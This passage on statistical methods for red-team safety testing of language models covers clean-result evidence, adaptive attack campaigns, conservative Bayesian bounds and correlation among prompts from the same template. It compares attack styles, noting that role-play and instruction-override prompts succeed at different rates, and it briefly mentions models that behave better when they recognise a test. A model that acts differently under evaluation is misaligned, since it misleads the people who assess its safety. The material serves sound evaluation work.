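If the budget is 100,000 trials, r = 1/2, and a clean result must at least halve the odds that the model has the unacceptable failure rate, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 uses. If the unacceptable rate is lower than that, no clean result within the budget can halve the odds. Using a model that never fails as the alternative, instead of one that fails half as often, only lowers p_min to 0.0007%.

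Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, lies below the boundary, since the relevant rates are largely unmeasured. For a danger that does lie below it, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets. A tester can also move the boundary by changing the judge. A stricter judge counts borderline answers as failures, and the resulting higher rate may be high enough to detect by testing.

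Kaur assumes a figure of 100,000, and a program can send a model many more prompts than that. But N is the number of independent trials, so another 100,000 prompts from the same 40 templates may add little to it.

### One failure compared with a clean result

The same comparison of two rates shows how much evidence a single failure carries. One failure in n trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

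(1/r) · [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n−1).

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and it is tested on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is 0.375 bits of evidence. A single failure multiplies them by 1.54, which is 0.625 bits. If both rates are lower but one is still twice the other, the evidence from a clean result approaches zero and the evidence from a single failure approaches one bit. At rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%, the failure provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean result.

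The two results carry equal evidence when the higher rate is approximately

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and 0.069% for 1,000. Above this crossing rate the clean result is stronger, because failures would be common enough for their absence to be surprising. At a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 3.8 bits and a single failure 2.8 bits.

At a 1% rate, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so finding just one is evidence for the lower rate. A clean result would also favour the model, but more strongly. As Kaur notes, the effect of a single failure changes direction at twice the crossing rate, where it is not evidence either way. For 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the model but weighs less than a clean result would have weighed in its favour only at rates between 0.133% and about 0.27%.

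A developer may instead want to know whether the model can produce a forbidden output at all. A reproducible failure is then far more informative than a clean result. If the procedure has a 5% chance of reporting a failure that isn't real, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 20. A clean result hardly changes those odds when the output is rare, because a capable model would probably have passed too. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 20 with figures such as 0.77, since they apply to different questions.

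### Attackers who adapt

The boundary looks discouraging partly because a fixed list of prompts is a weak instrument. A skilled attacker who adjusts each prompt to the last reply may succeed against nearly every unsafe model. The trial is then a whole campaign. Let q_unsafe be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q_safe the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns, all unsuccessful, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

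[(1 − q_unsafe)/(1 − q_safe)]^n.

Kaur gives an example in which q_unsafe is 90% and q_safe is 10%. One unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds by nine (3.17 bits), two divide them by 81, and three by 729. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the fixed list needs about 4,400 clean prompts to match one campaign.

A high success rate isn't enough, however. If the attackers succeed 90% of the time against both unsafe and acceptable models, a failed campaign doesn't change the odds. If they succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than a single campaign in the previous example. Kaur rejects the attack success rate as a measure of a red team's value because it covers only one of the two probabilities.

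Testers can estimate q_unsafe by running the procedure on a model known to have the flaw. Estimating q_safe is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, but an upper limit is enough. If q_unsafe is 90% and q_safe is at most 50%, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by at least five. Both estimates also assume that the tested model reacts to the attack as the reference models did. Kaur points out that if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

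This argument is a good reason to spend money on skilled attackers as well as on longer lists of prompts. But a failed campaign distinguishes between two kinds of model without measuring how often either fails in ordinary use. A tester who wants that figure still needs beliefs about failure rates.

### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

Comparing two failure rates ignores all the others, and choosing a full prior means asserting more than most testers know. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids both problems. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result using whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this worst-case prior as the most conservative beliefs consistent with the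 assessor's statements. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to dependent tests and relates it to robust Bayesian analysis, the study of how much a conclusion changes when its inputs change.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states a single belief, that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ. Here ε is the developers' engineering goal, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that they have met it. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n clean trials, that the rate is at most a required bound b, which is higher than ε.

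The posterior confidence that the failure rate is at most b is A/(A + B). Here A is the prior probability of rates up to b, with each rate p weighted by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a system with that rate passes all n trials. B is the same quantity for rates above b. The worst prior makes A as small and B as large as the stated belief allows.

The prior assigns probability θ to failure rates between 0 and ε, so this probability always counts towards A. It contributes least, θ(1 − ε)^n, when all of it is at ε, because a clean result is less likely at ε than at any lower rate.

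The assessor has said nothing about the remaining 1 − θ except that it lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would help the claim, so the worst prior places all of it above b. A very high rate would do little damage there, because a model that fails often would almost certainly have failed during the test. The most damaging place is just above b, where the model misses the requirement by a hair and has the best chance of passing anyway. The contribution to B then approaches (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n, and the lowest possible confidence in the bound is

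θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a model's failure rate is at most 0.01%, requires a bound of 0.1%, and sees 1,000 clean independent trials. The formula gives

0.75 × 0.905 / (0.75 × 0.905 + 0.25 × 0.368) ≈ 0.88.

The assessor can be at least 88% confident in the bound, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. In terms of odds, the calculation compares two rates, as before, with ε as the lower rate and b as the higher. Comparing just these two rates gives the exact worst case for everyone who holds the stated belief.

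The next table shows how much depends on θ, with ε fixed at 0.01%.

| Prior confidence θ | Confidence in at most 0.1% after 1,000 clean trials | Confidence in at most 0.3% after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials for 95% confidence in at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 67% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 95% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 88% | 98% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 830 |

The classical method requires 2,995 clean trials for a 95% bound of 0.1%. The conservative method can therefore require less testing if the assessor has good reason to be confident beforehand. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. Their required bound is human drivers' rate of about one death per 92 million miles, and their goal is a hundredth of that rate. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars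 meet the goal, and 476 million with 10%.

No amount of clean testing supports a bound below ε. If b is 0.005%, all of the 75% could lie between 0.005% and 0.01%, so the lowest possible confidence in b is zero. An assessor who wants to claim a rate below ε first has to state and defend a belief about rates that low.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior depends on the question. If the assessor in the example wants the expected failure rate instead, the worst prior places the uncertain 25% at a rate of about 0.12%, which gives an expected rate of 0.021%. That prior contains no rate above 0.3%, so reusing it to assess whether the failure rate is below 0.3% would give 100% confidence, whereas the true lower limit on confidence is 98%.

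### Failures and new versions

Under the stated belief, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence in any bound below a failure rate of 1 to zero, however many trials the model passed. This happens because the belief allows all of the probability θ to lie at a rate of exactly zero, which a failure rules out. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues add a second belief, that the rate can't be below some tiny positive value. For cars, they set this minimum at one death in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine may fail even if the software is perfect.

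Even with this lower limit, making up for a failure takes a lot of testing. In one of their examples, a car company with 90% prior confidence has seen one death and wants 95% confidence in a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. It needs 3.88 billion miles in total, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. After a very long clean record, the extra clean testing needed to make up for one new failure approaches 1/ε trials, or 10,000 when the goal ε is 0.01%.

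Developers of language models often test one version and release the next. Zhao and colleagues handle this by adding a belief φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 100%, every clean trial of the old version counts fully for the new one. Otherwise, the worst prior assigns probability 1 − φ to the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the bound.

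In this example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and φ is 90%. After 1,000 clean trials of the old version and none of the new one, the worst-case confidence that the new version meets the 0.01% bound is 75%, compared with 88% for the old version. Worst-case confidence in the new version rises to 81% after 3,000 clean trials of the old version, but falls to 71% after 10,000. This is because a very long clean record suggests that the old version's failure rate was extremely low, and the worst-case prior assumes that the new version is worse in exactly that case.

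The same effect appears in their figures for cars. Suppose the old version has just reached the required confidence, with 69 million miles and no deaths. With φ at 99%, the new version needs another 19 million miles. With φ at 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million the old version needed. The assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but has said only how the new version compares with the old. A developer who can defend a direct belief about the new version should therefore state it too.

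### Several beliefs at once

An assessor may assign probabilities to several ranges of failure rates, such as 75% to rates up to 0.01%, 15% to rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, and 10% to anything higher. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an ordinary Bayesian calculation for each prior that fits such probabilities and find the worst case among them. Their results cover any number of ranges, with or without observed failures. Earlier papers had solved special cases one at a time.

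They ask for the lowest possible chance that a program will get through its next m uses without a failure. Each range's probability again gathers at a single point. After a clean result, there is one critical rate y. Ranges below it place their probability at their upper ends, ranges above it at their lower ends, and the range that contains y places its probability at y itself. The lowest possible chance is then

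(1 − y)^m · (n + m)/n,

where y is the rate at which this expression agrees with the prediction from the gathered prior.

In the running example, the assessor's only stated belief is that the rate is at most 0.01% with 75% probability. This makes y about 0.087% and the chance of another 1,000 clean uses at least 84%. Even this worst case is higher than the 50% under the uniform prior and the 71% under the Jeffreys prior, because the stated belief is much more favourable. The uniform prior assigns only 0.01% probability to rates of 0.01% or less, and the Jeffreys prior assigns 0.6%. The worst-case chance of a million further clean uses is practically zero, since even a rate of 0.01% implies about a hundred failures and the assessor has not claimed that the rate is any lower.

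Salako and Muhammad also show how much a full prior can add to an assessor's actual beliefs. They return to Littlewood and Wright's reactor example, in which a uniform prior and 4,602 clean demands gave a 99% chance that the next 46 would also be clean. They keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: up to one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the same 99% chance requires 46,861 clean demands. The worst case puts the top range's probability at a failure rate of about 0.024%, where a long clean run is much more likely than at the high rates over which the uniform prior spreads that probability. As the assessor specifies more and narrower ranges, the worst case approaches the result from the full prior. The uniform prior's apparent nine-tenths reduction in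 testing therefore depended on its detailed shape, which few assessors could defend.

### Ranges of priors for language models

A tester can report the results from a range of priors instead of only the worst case. The Beta priors in the previous section, for example, gave upper bounds from 0.06% to 0.30%. Statisticians call such a range of results an envelope, and the general approach imprecise probability.

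Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build a method for language models, HIP-LLM, on this idea. They divide a model's uses into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The success rates in a domain's subdomains share a Beta prior with mean μ and strength ν. The strength works like a number of imaginary observations, and a larger ν means the subdomains are expected to have more similar success rates. A result in one subdomain therefore changes the estimates for the others in its domain, which was not possible with the previous section's separate priors for each prompt. The assessor is also uncertain about μ and ν, and gives ranges for the four parameters that describe this uncertainty.

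In one of their examples, an assessor believes that a model succeeds in 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. They express the expected success rate as a Beta(a, b) distribution with a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. Because a and b vary separately, these ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, which has a mean of 67%, below the range the assessor believes. An assessor should therefore check the extreme combinations of a and b before using such ranges, since they may include beliefs that nobody meant to express.

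They tested the method on four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two sets of coding tasks and two of reading tasks. Changing the ranges for a and b mainly moved the envelope up or down, while changing the ranges for the strength of the shared prior mainly made it wider or narrower. The models failed in roughly 10% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the set, so we can learn little from these experiments about how well the method works when failures are very rare.

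An envelope of medians from different priors reflects only the disagreement between those priors, so testers need to add the uncertainty from the limited sample. In a simulation with 1,900 tasks and a true success rate of 58.6%, the medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, all below the true rate. The widest 90% interval, from 54.5% to 61.0%, did contain it.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the method to systems in which several models work together. Its example is a program that reads the hazard statements for a chemical from saved web pages. Three models read each page and a majority vote decides which statements to keep. If the vote itself goes wrong with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system's failure probability is

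v + (1 − v)Φ.

This counts any two failures as a system failure, although the vote can still be correct when two models miss different statements. Adding models can lower Φ, but it can't bring the total below v.

The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs, and the envelope for its average failure rate was 0.05% to 3.6%. For the voting system, the envelope calculated from the three models' separate results was 3.6% to 6.2%, so voting protected against the weakest model without clearly improving on the best. The 90 runs covered only nine chemicals, with ten runs each. When the analysis counted chemicals instead of runs, GPT-5-mini's envelope widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%, so most of the clean result's apparent strength came from counting repeated runs on the same chemical as new tests.

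The shared prior also affects the estimates for a subdomain where no failures were seen. All three models were perfect on chemicals with a single hazard statement, in 18 to 20 runs each, but the upper ends of their envelopes there were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. The models that failed more on the harder chemicals had the higher upper ends. This makes sense if failures on hard cases are evidence about easy ones, but the tester has to believe that to accept the figures.

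The same paper handles uncertainty about use by giving a range for each category's expected share. If m of M logged uses belong to a category, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight the assessor gives to prior opinion. With s = 2 and no recognised attacks among 1,000 logged uses, the expected share of attacks is between 0 and 0.2%.

### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

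An obvious objection to conservative inference is that nobody holds the priors it uses. No reasonable assessor thinks that a model's failure rate is either exactly 0.01% or just above 0.1%. The prior also changes with the question. If the same assessor is asked about a bound of 0.3%, the 25% probability placed just above 0.1% moves to just above 0.3%. The results can look absurd as well. Salako and Muhammad describe cases in which one failure makes the worst-case chance of future success zero, no matter how many successes come before or after it.

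They reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and that the worst prior is only one way of filling in what the assessor left open. If that prior leads to an unwelcome conclusion, the evidence was too weak to rule that conclusion out. They call it "misguided" to assume that a result of zero must be too conservative, because the assessor can prevent such a result by justifying a belief that the program is very reliable but not perfect.

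The reply is convincing about what the number means. The 88% in the example is a lower limit on the confidence that the stated belief supports. Someone who thinks it too low must hold some further belief, and can add it. Putting 15 of the doubtful 25 percentage points between 0.01% and 0.1% raises the worst-case confidence from 88% to 95%, but the assessor has a basis for the higher figure only if they can defend that placement.

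A lower limit is less useful for comparing options. Two models may have the same worst-case confidence even though one is probably much safer, and the limit for a new version can fall when the old version passes more tests. It helps to report the confidence under the most favourable prior too. In the example, the doubtful 25% could lie entirely below the required bound, which would give 100% confidence. The stated belief is therefore consistent with confidence from 88% to 100%.

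More seriously, the method takes the worst case over everything except the assessor's starting beliefs. If the assessor says 75% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the correct limit is 71%, and the calculation won't show the mistake. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting assessors give ranges for these probabilities, which would help those who know they are unsure. For cars, Zhao and colleagues would base θ on the record of similar systems and on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify separately. Developers rarely have comparable evidence for a language model itself. An assessor who can't defend any positive θ for the chosen goal gets a worst-case confidence of zero, even after a million clean trials.

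## Test cases that come in families

Most of the calculations so far have counted the running example's 1,000 clean prompts as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, although they come from only 40 templates. Counting templates instead would make this evidence much weaker, as counting chemicals instead of runs did in the hazard-statement example. A tester who can say how strongly the tests in a family are related doesn't have to choose between the two counts.

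### Why tests in a family pass or fail together

A template gives all its prompts the same disguise, and some disguises work much better than others. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts for four models that accept both text and images. They estimated the chance of a harmful response at 28.5% for prompts that asked the model to play a role and 4.7% for prompts that told it to ignore its instructions. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also found large differences between kinds of attack. Role play, templates, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format were among the most successful.

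Paraphrases share a request instead of a disguise, so their outcomes depend on how well the model handles the subject of that request. Without attacks, the models in the MLCommons benchmark gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of prompts about violent crime and 20.3% of prompts about sexual content. With attacks, the rates for different subjects ranged only from 14.8% to 22.7%. Knowing a prompt's subject therefore helps a lot in predicting the outcome of a plain request, but less for an attack.

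Repeated samples of one prompt differ only in the model's random choice of words. For each prompt, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 responses that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated with different random seeds and temperatures. A single response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses matched it about 95% of the time. A second sample sometimes catches a failure that the first missed, but it usually repeats the first verdict.

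### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Score each test 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let p be the average failure rate. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two tests in the same family:

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The correlation ρ is 0 if the tests are independent and 1 if each family always passes or fails as a whole. Rearranging the formula shows that once one test in a family has failed, the chance that another test in that family fails is p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 1% and ρ is 0.1, a single failure raises that chance from 1% to 10.9%.

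Correlation makes the total number of failures more variable. The variance of the number of failures in a family of m tests is the sum of m variances, each equal to p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). The total is

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the tests were independent, the variance would be m · p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the estimate of the average failure rate from 1,000 prompts is about as precise as one from 294 independent prompts. This assumes that families are independent of one another, which is false if one cause affects the whole campaign.

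A family's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is ten when ρ is 0.1. Sampling each prompt repeatedly does not remove this limit. Suppose the red team samples ten responses to each of its 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt and 0.1 between responses to different prompts in a family. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 + 240 × 0.1 = 29.5, so the 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of 339, only 15% more than one response per prompt would give.

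### A separate failure rate for each family

The design effect describes the variance of the failure count, but interpreting a clean result requires the probability that the count is zero. To calculate that probability, we need a model of how failure rates vary between families. The usual model draws each family's failure rate θ from a Beta(a, b) distribution, then treats the tests in that family as independent trials that each fail with probability θ. The number of failures per family then has a beta-binomial distribution. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind for benchmark scores, where information about the other tasks stabilizes the estimate for a task with few questions.

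The two parameters follow from p and ρ. The average rate is p = a/(a + b). The probability that two tests in a family both fail is the average of θ², so ρ equals the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p). For a Beta distribution this works out as

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

A small a + b means that failure rates differ greatly between families. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the parameters are a = 0.09 and b = 8.91.

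Beta updating then gives the chance that a whole family passes. After j passes, the distribution of the family's failure rate is Beta(a, b + j), so the next test fails with probability a/(a + b + j). In terms of p and ρ, this is p/(1 + jρ/(1 − ρ)). The chance that all m tests pass is the product

[1 − p] · [1 − p/(1 + ρ/(1 − ρ))] · … · [1 − p/(1 + (m − 1)ρ/(1 − ρ))].

In the running example, the first prompt in a family has a 1% chance of failing. If it passes, the second has a 0.9% chance, and if the first 24 pass, the last has a 0.27% chance. The whole family passes with probability 0.884, and all 40 families pass with probability 0.884⁴⁰, or about 0.007. If the prompts were independent, the chance that they all pass would be about 0.00004. Correlation within families therefore makes a model with a 1% failure rate more than 150 times as likely to pass the campaign.

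When failures are rare, ln(1 − x) ≈ −x turns the product into a sum. The m tests in a family count as

S = Σ 1/(1 + jρ/(1 − ρ)), with j running from 0 to m − 1,

independent tests. Each term shows how much a pass still counts after j earlier passes in the same family. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, S is 12.3, so the campaign counts as about 494 independent tests. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of 3/494, or 0.6%, twice the bound for independent prompts.

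The next table compares this calculation with the common shortcut of putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula (1 − p)^n.

| ρ | Chance of a clean result at a 1% failure rate, Beta model | 95% bound, Beta model | Effective sample size | 95% bound from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 294 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 1.2% | 122 | 2.4% |
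| 0.5 | 22% | 2.0% | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 5.2% | 44 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 7.2% | 40 | 7.2% |

The two methods agree at the extremes of 1,000 separate trials and 40. Between them, the shortcut gives a higher bound. At ρ = 0.1, the chance of a clean result is 0.05 under the shortcut, about seven times the chance under the Beta model.

All these figures treat the 40 templates as a sample from a much larger set of possible attack ideas. If the 40 families covered every kind of use in equal shares, the 0.3% bound would still hold, however much their failure rates differed. The chance of a clean result overall would be the product of each family's chance of a clean result, and for a given average failure rate that product is largest when all the rates are equal. Clustering weakens the evidence because the next user may bring a template that the red team didn't think of.

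### Why the effective sample size misleads after a clean result

With 1,000 prompts and a 1% failure rate, the red team should expect ten failures, whatever the value of ρ. Correlation only changes how those failures cluster within families. The campaign is clean if no family contains a failure, so we need to consider how many families contain at least one.

Under the Beta model with ρ = 0.1, each family has an 11.6% chance of containing at least one failure. On average, 4.7 of the 40 families do, with about 2.1 failures in each. The effective sample size formula implies fewer, larger clusters, because it divides the ten expected failures by 3.4 to get 2.9. With 2.9 expected independent failures, a campaign has about a 5% chance of finding none.

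The figure of 3.4 is so large because it is an average over failures instead of families. If one failure is picked at random, the expected number of failures in its family, including itself, is 1 + 24 × 0.109, or 3.6. For very rare failures, this falls to the design effect of 3.4. A family with eight failures is eight times as likely to be picked as a family with one, so this average overstates the number of failures in a typical family that has any. For the same reason, averaging the class sizes that students report gives a higher figure than averaging over the school's list of classes.

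When failures are rare, the effective-sample-size shortcut never overstates the chance of detecting one. If K is the number of failures in a family, the chance of at least one failure is, by a standard inequality, no smaller than the square of K's average divided by the average of K². For rare failures, this bound is approximately mp/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], the chance of detection implied by the effective sample size. The chance and the bound are equal only if every family that fails contains the same number of failures, as happens when ρ is 1.

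The shortcut is therefore cautious, but it can lead to a lot of unnecessary testing. To reach a bound of 0.3% with ρ = 0.1, a red team needs about 81 clean families of 25 prompts under the Beta model and about 136 under the effective sample size shortcut. Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula a rough heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial calculation instead. Kaur also advises reporting the ordinary exact interval for the actual number of tests next to the adjusted one, so that readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

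Under both methods, adding new families is better than enlarging existing ones. Suppose the red team can write another 1,000 prompts. If it writes 25 more from each existing template, the bound under the Beta model falls from 0.6% to 0.43%. If it writes 40 new templates with 25 prompts each, the bound falls to 0.3%. New templates take more thought than new prompts, but in this example they are clearly worth the extra effort.

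### The same correlation can give different answers

The Beta distribution is convenient, but failure rates may not follow it. Suppose that about 9.2% of families are vulnerable, that each test in a vulnerable family fails 10.9% of the time, and that tests in the other families never fail. The average failure rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but the chance of a clean result is now 0.027, almost four times the chance under the Beta model.

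The chance is higher because the failures are concentrated in fewer families. On average, 3.5 families contain a failure, compared with 4.7 under the Beta model, which also gives many families a small but positive failure rate.

No other distribution of family rates with the same average and the same ρ makes a clean result more likely than the split into immune and vulnerable families. A family with failure rate θ passes with probability (1 − θ)^25. The quadratic in θ that equals this function at θ = 0 and is tangent to it at θ = 0.109 lies on or above it everywhere between 0 and 1. The average of the quadratic depends only on the mean and variance of θ, which p and ρ determine, so it is an upper limit on the chance that a family passes. The split into immune and vulnerable families reaches that limit because its only rates are 0 and 0.109, where the two curves meet.

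At the other extreme, about 0.1% of families always fail and the rest fail 0.9% of the time. The chance of a clean result is then about 0.0001. A tester who knows that the average rate is 1% and that ρ is 0.1 can therefore say only that the chance lies between 0.0001 and 0.027. Even the upper limit is below the 0.05 calculated from the effective sample size.

A tester who is willing to state ρ but nothing else about how families differ can use these limits to get a bound. For ρ = 0.1, the least favourable arrangement gives a 95% upper bound of 0.8%, compared with 0.6% under the Beta model, so dropping the Beta assumption raises the bound only modestly. This approach applies the caution of conservative Bayesian inference to the spread of failure rates between families.

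The assumption matters more for large families. With rare failures and ρ = 0.1, a family of 25 counts as 12.3 independent tests under the Beta model and 9.3 under the arrangement with immune families. For a family of 100, the counts are 22.9 and 10.0. Under the Beta model, more prompts from the same template keep revealing lower failure rates, but at a slowing pace. If a family is either immune or fails one time in ten, 25 passes make it likely that the family is immune, and 75 more add very little.

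*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) replaces the single Beta distribution with a mixture of several, which can represent a large group of nearly immune families alongside a small vulnerable one. The paper also treats prompt templates as the units that vary, so an evaluator can estimate how much a model's performance depends on the template. However, fitting the mixture requires results that differ between templates, and a campaign with no failures doesn't provide them.

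### Standard errors that vanish

In 2024, the usual advice for grouped test questions was to adjust the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended a method from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. The ordinary squared standard error is the variance of the scores divided by the number of questions, n. The clustered version adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

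SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where s_i and s_j are the scores of two different questions in a group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to be above or below average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. If all the groups in a test were the same size, ρ would be roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

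The method doesn't work when no test case fails. Every score then equals the average, so every product in the sum is zero, and the ordinary standard error is zero too. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%, whether the campaign had 40 prompts or 40,000.

Resampling has the same problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups of questions from the results. This is a sensible way to handle groups, but every sample drawn from 40 families with no failures also has no failures, so the interval has no width. The software also offers intervals for single proportions that keep some width in this case, but Chandrahas warns that they assume independent scores. A tester who finds no failures in grouped prompts therefore has to choose between an interval that ignores the groups and one with no width.

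Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make a broader case against standard errors for small tests. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. To check intervals based on the theorem, they simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. This share, called coverage, should be 95% for a 95% interval.

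Their simulation with independent questions drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, then generated 200 test results for each accuracy at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior came close to the intended coverage at every size, as did the Wilson interval, a classical alternative for proportions.

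They then simulated grouped questions with the same Beta model as above, drawing each group's accuracy from a Beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ now stands for the overall accuracy. A small d means that the groups differ widely, and ρ equals 1/(d + 1). Neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage for small tests. Of the methods they compared, only a hierarchical Bayesian analysis with the same group structure gave correct coverage at every test size. This analysis places a prior on θ and another on d, and estimates both from the results of all the groups.

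The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are good evidence against the standard-error methods, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian one. The main simulations drew their data from the same priors that the Bayesian analysis assumed, so its coverage there is correct by construction. In further simulations where the priors were wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the true value at least as often as those based on the central limit theorem. But the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is very different from testing a model that fails once in a thousand uses. At such low failure rates, the choice of priors matters much more.

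### Correlations that researchers have measured

Studies since 2025 have reported values of ρ from about 0.2 to above 0.9, but they define families differently and sometimes measure correlation on different scales.

Repeated answers to one prompt can be only moderately correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied whom language models name, using 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from four models. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407.

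Repeated attacks on the same harmful request can be more closely related. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran an automated attack from scratch several times on each of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. The correlation between two runs' success on the same request was 0.62. At that correlation, three runs per request provide about as much information as 1.3 independent runs. Each run was a complete search for a working prompt, so even a new campaign may not be an independent trial if it pursues the same goal.

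Asking the same judge again helps even less, because a judge that misses a violation once will probably miss it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between ratings of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated combination, adding more ratings would never provide the equivalent of two independent ones.

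One of the highest published correlations within families of questions is probably much too high. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 rules. It reports an average intraclass correlation of 0.896 and concludes that the questions are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. With a correlation that high, a model would get nearly all the questions right or nearly all of them wrong for most rules, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model had a score of exactly 0% or 100%.

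The paper's other results suggest a ρ of about 0.2. Accuracy varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.222, and intervals calculated by rule were 3.2 times as wide as those calculated by question. That ratio means a design effect of about 10, which with 44 questions per rule gives ρ ≈ 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. Comparing the variance between rules with the sampling variance of a rule's average score would give a value near 0.9, but the correct comparison is with the variance of a single answer. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on this figure. When the two best models were compared rule by rule, the difference was well within what chance could produce.

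Van Doren and Ford measured variation in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of failure to the chance of a pass. The variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between raters. Adding the standard allowance of 3.29 for chance in a single rating gives a correlation of about 0.50 between ratings for the same prompt. Part of this correlation is agreement between people who rated the same response.

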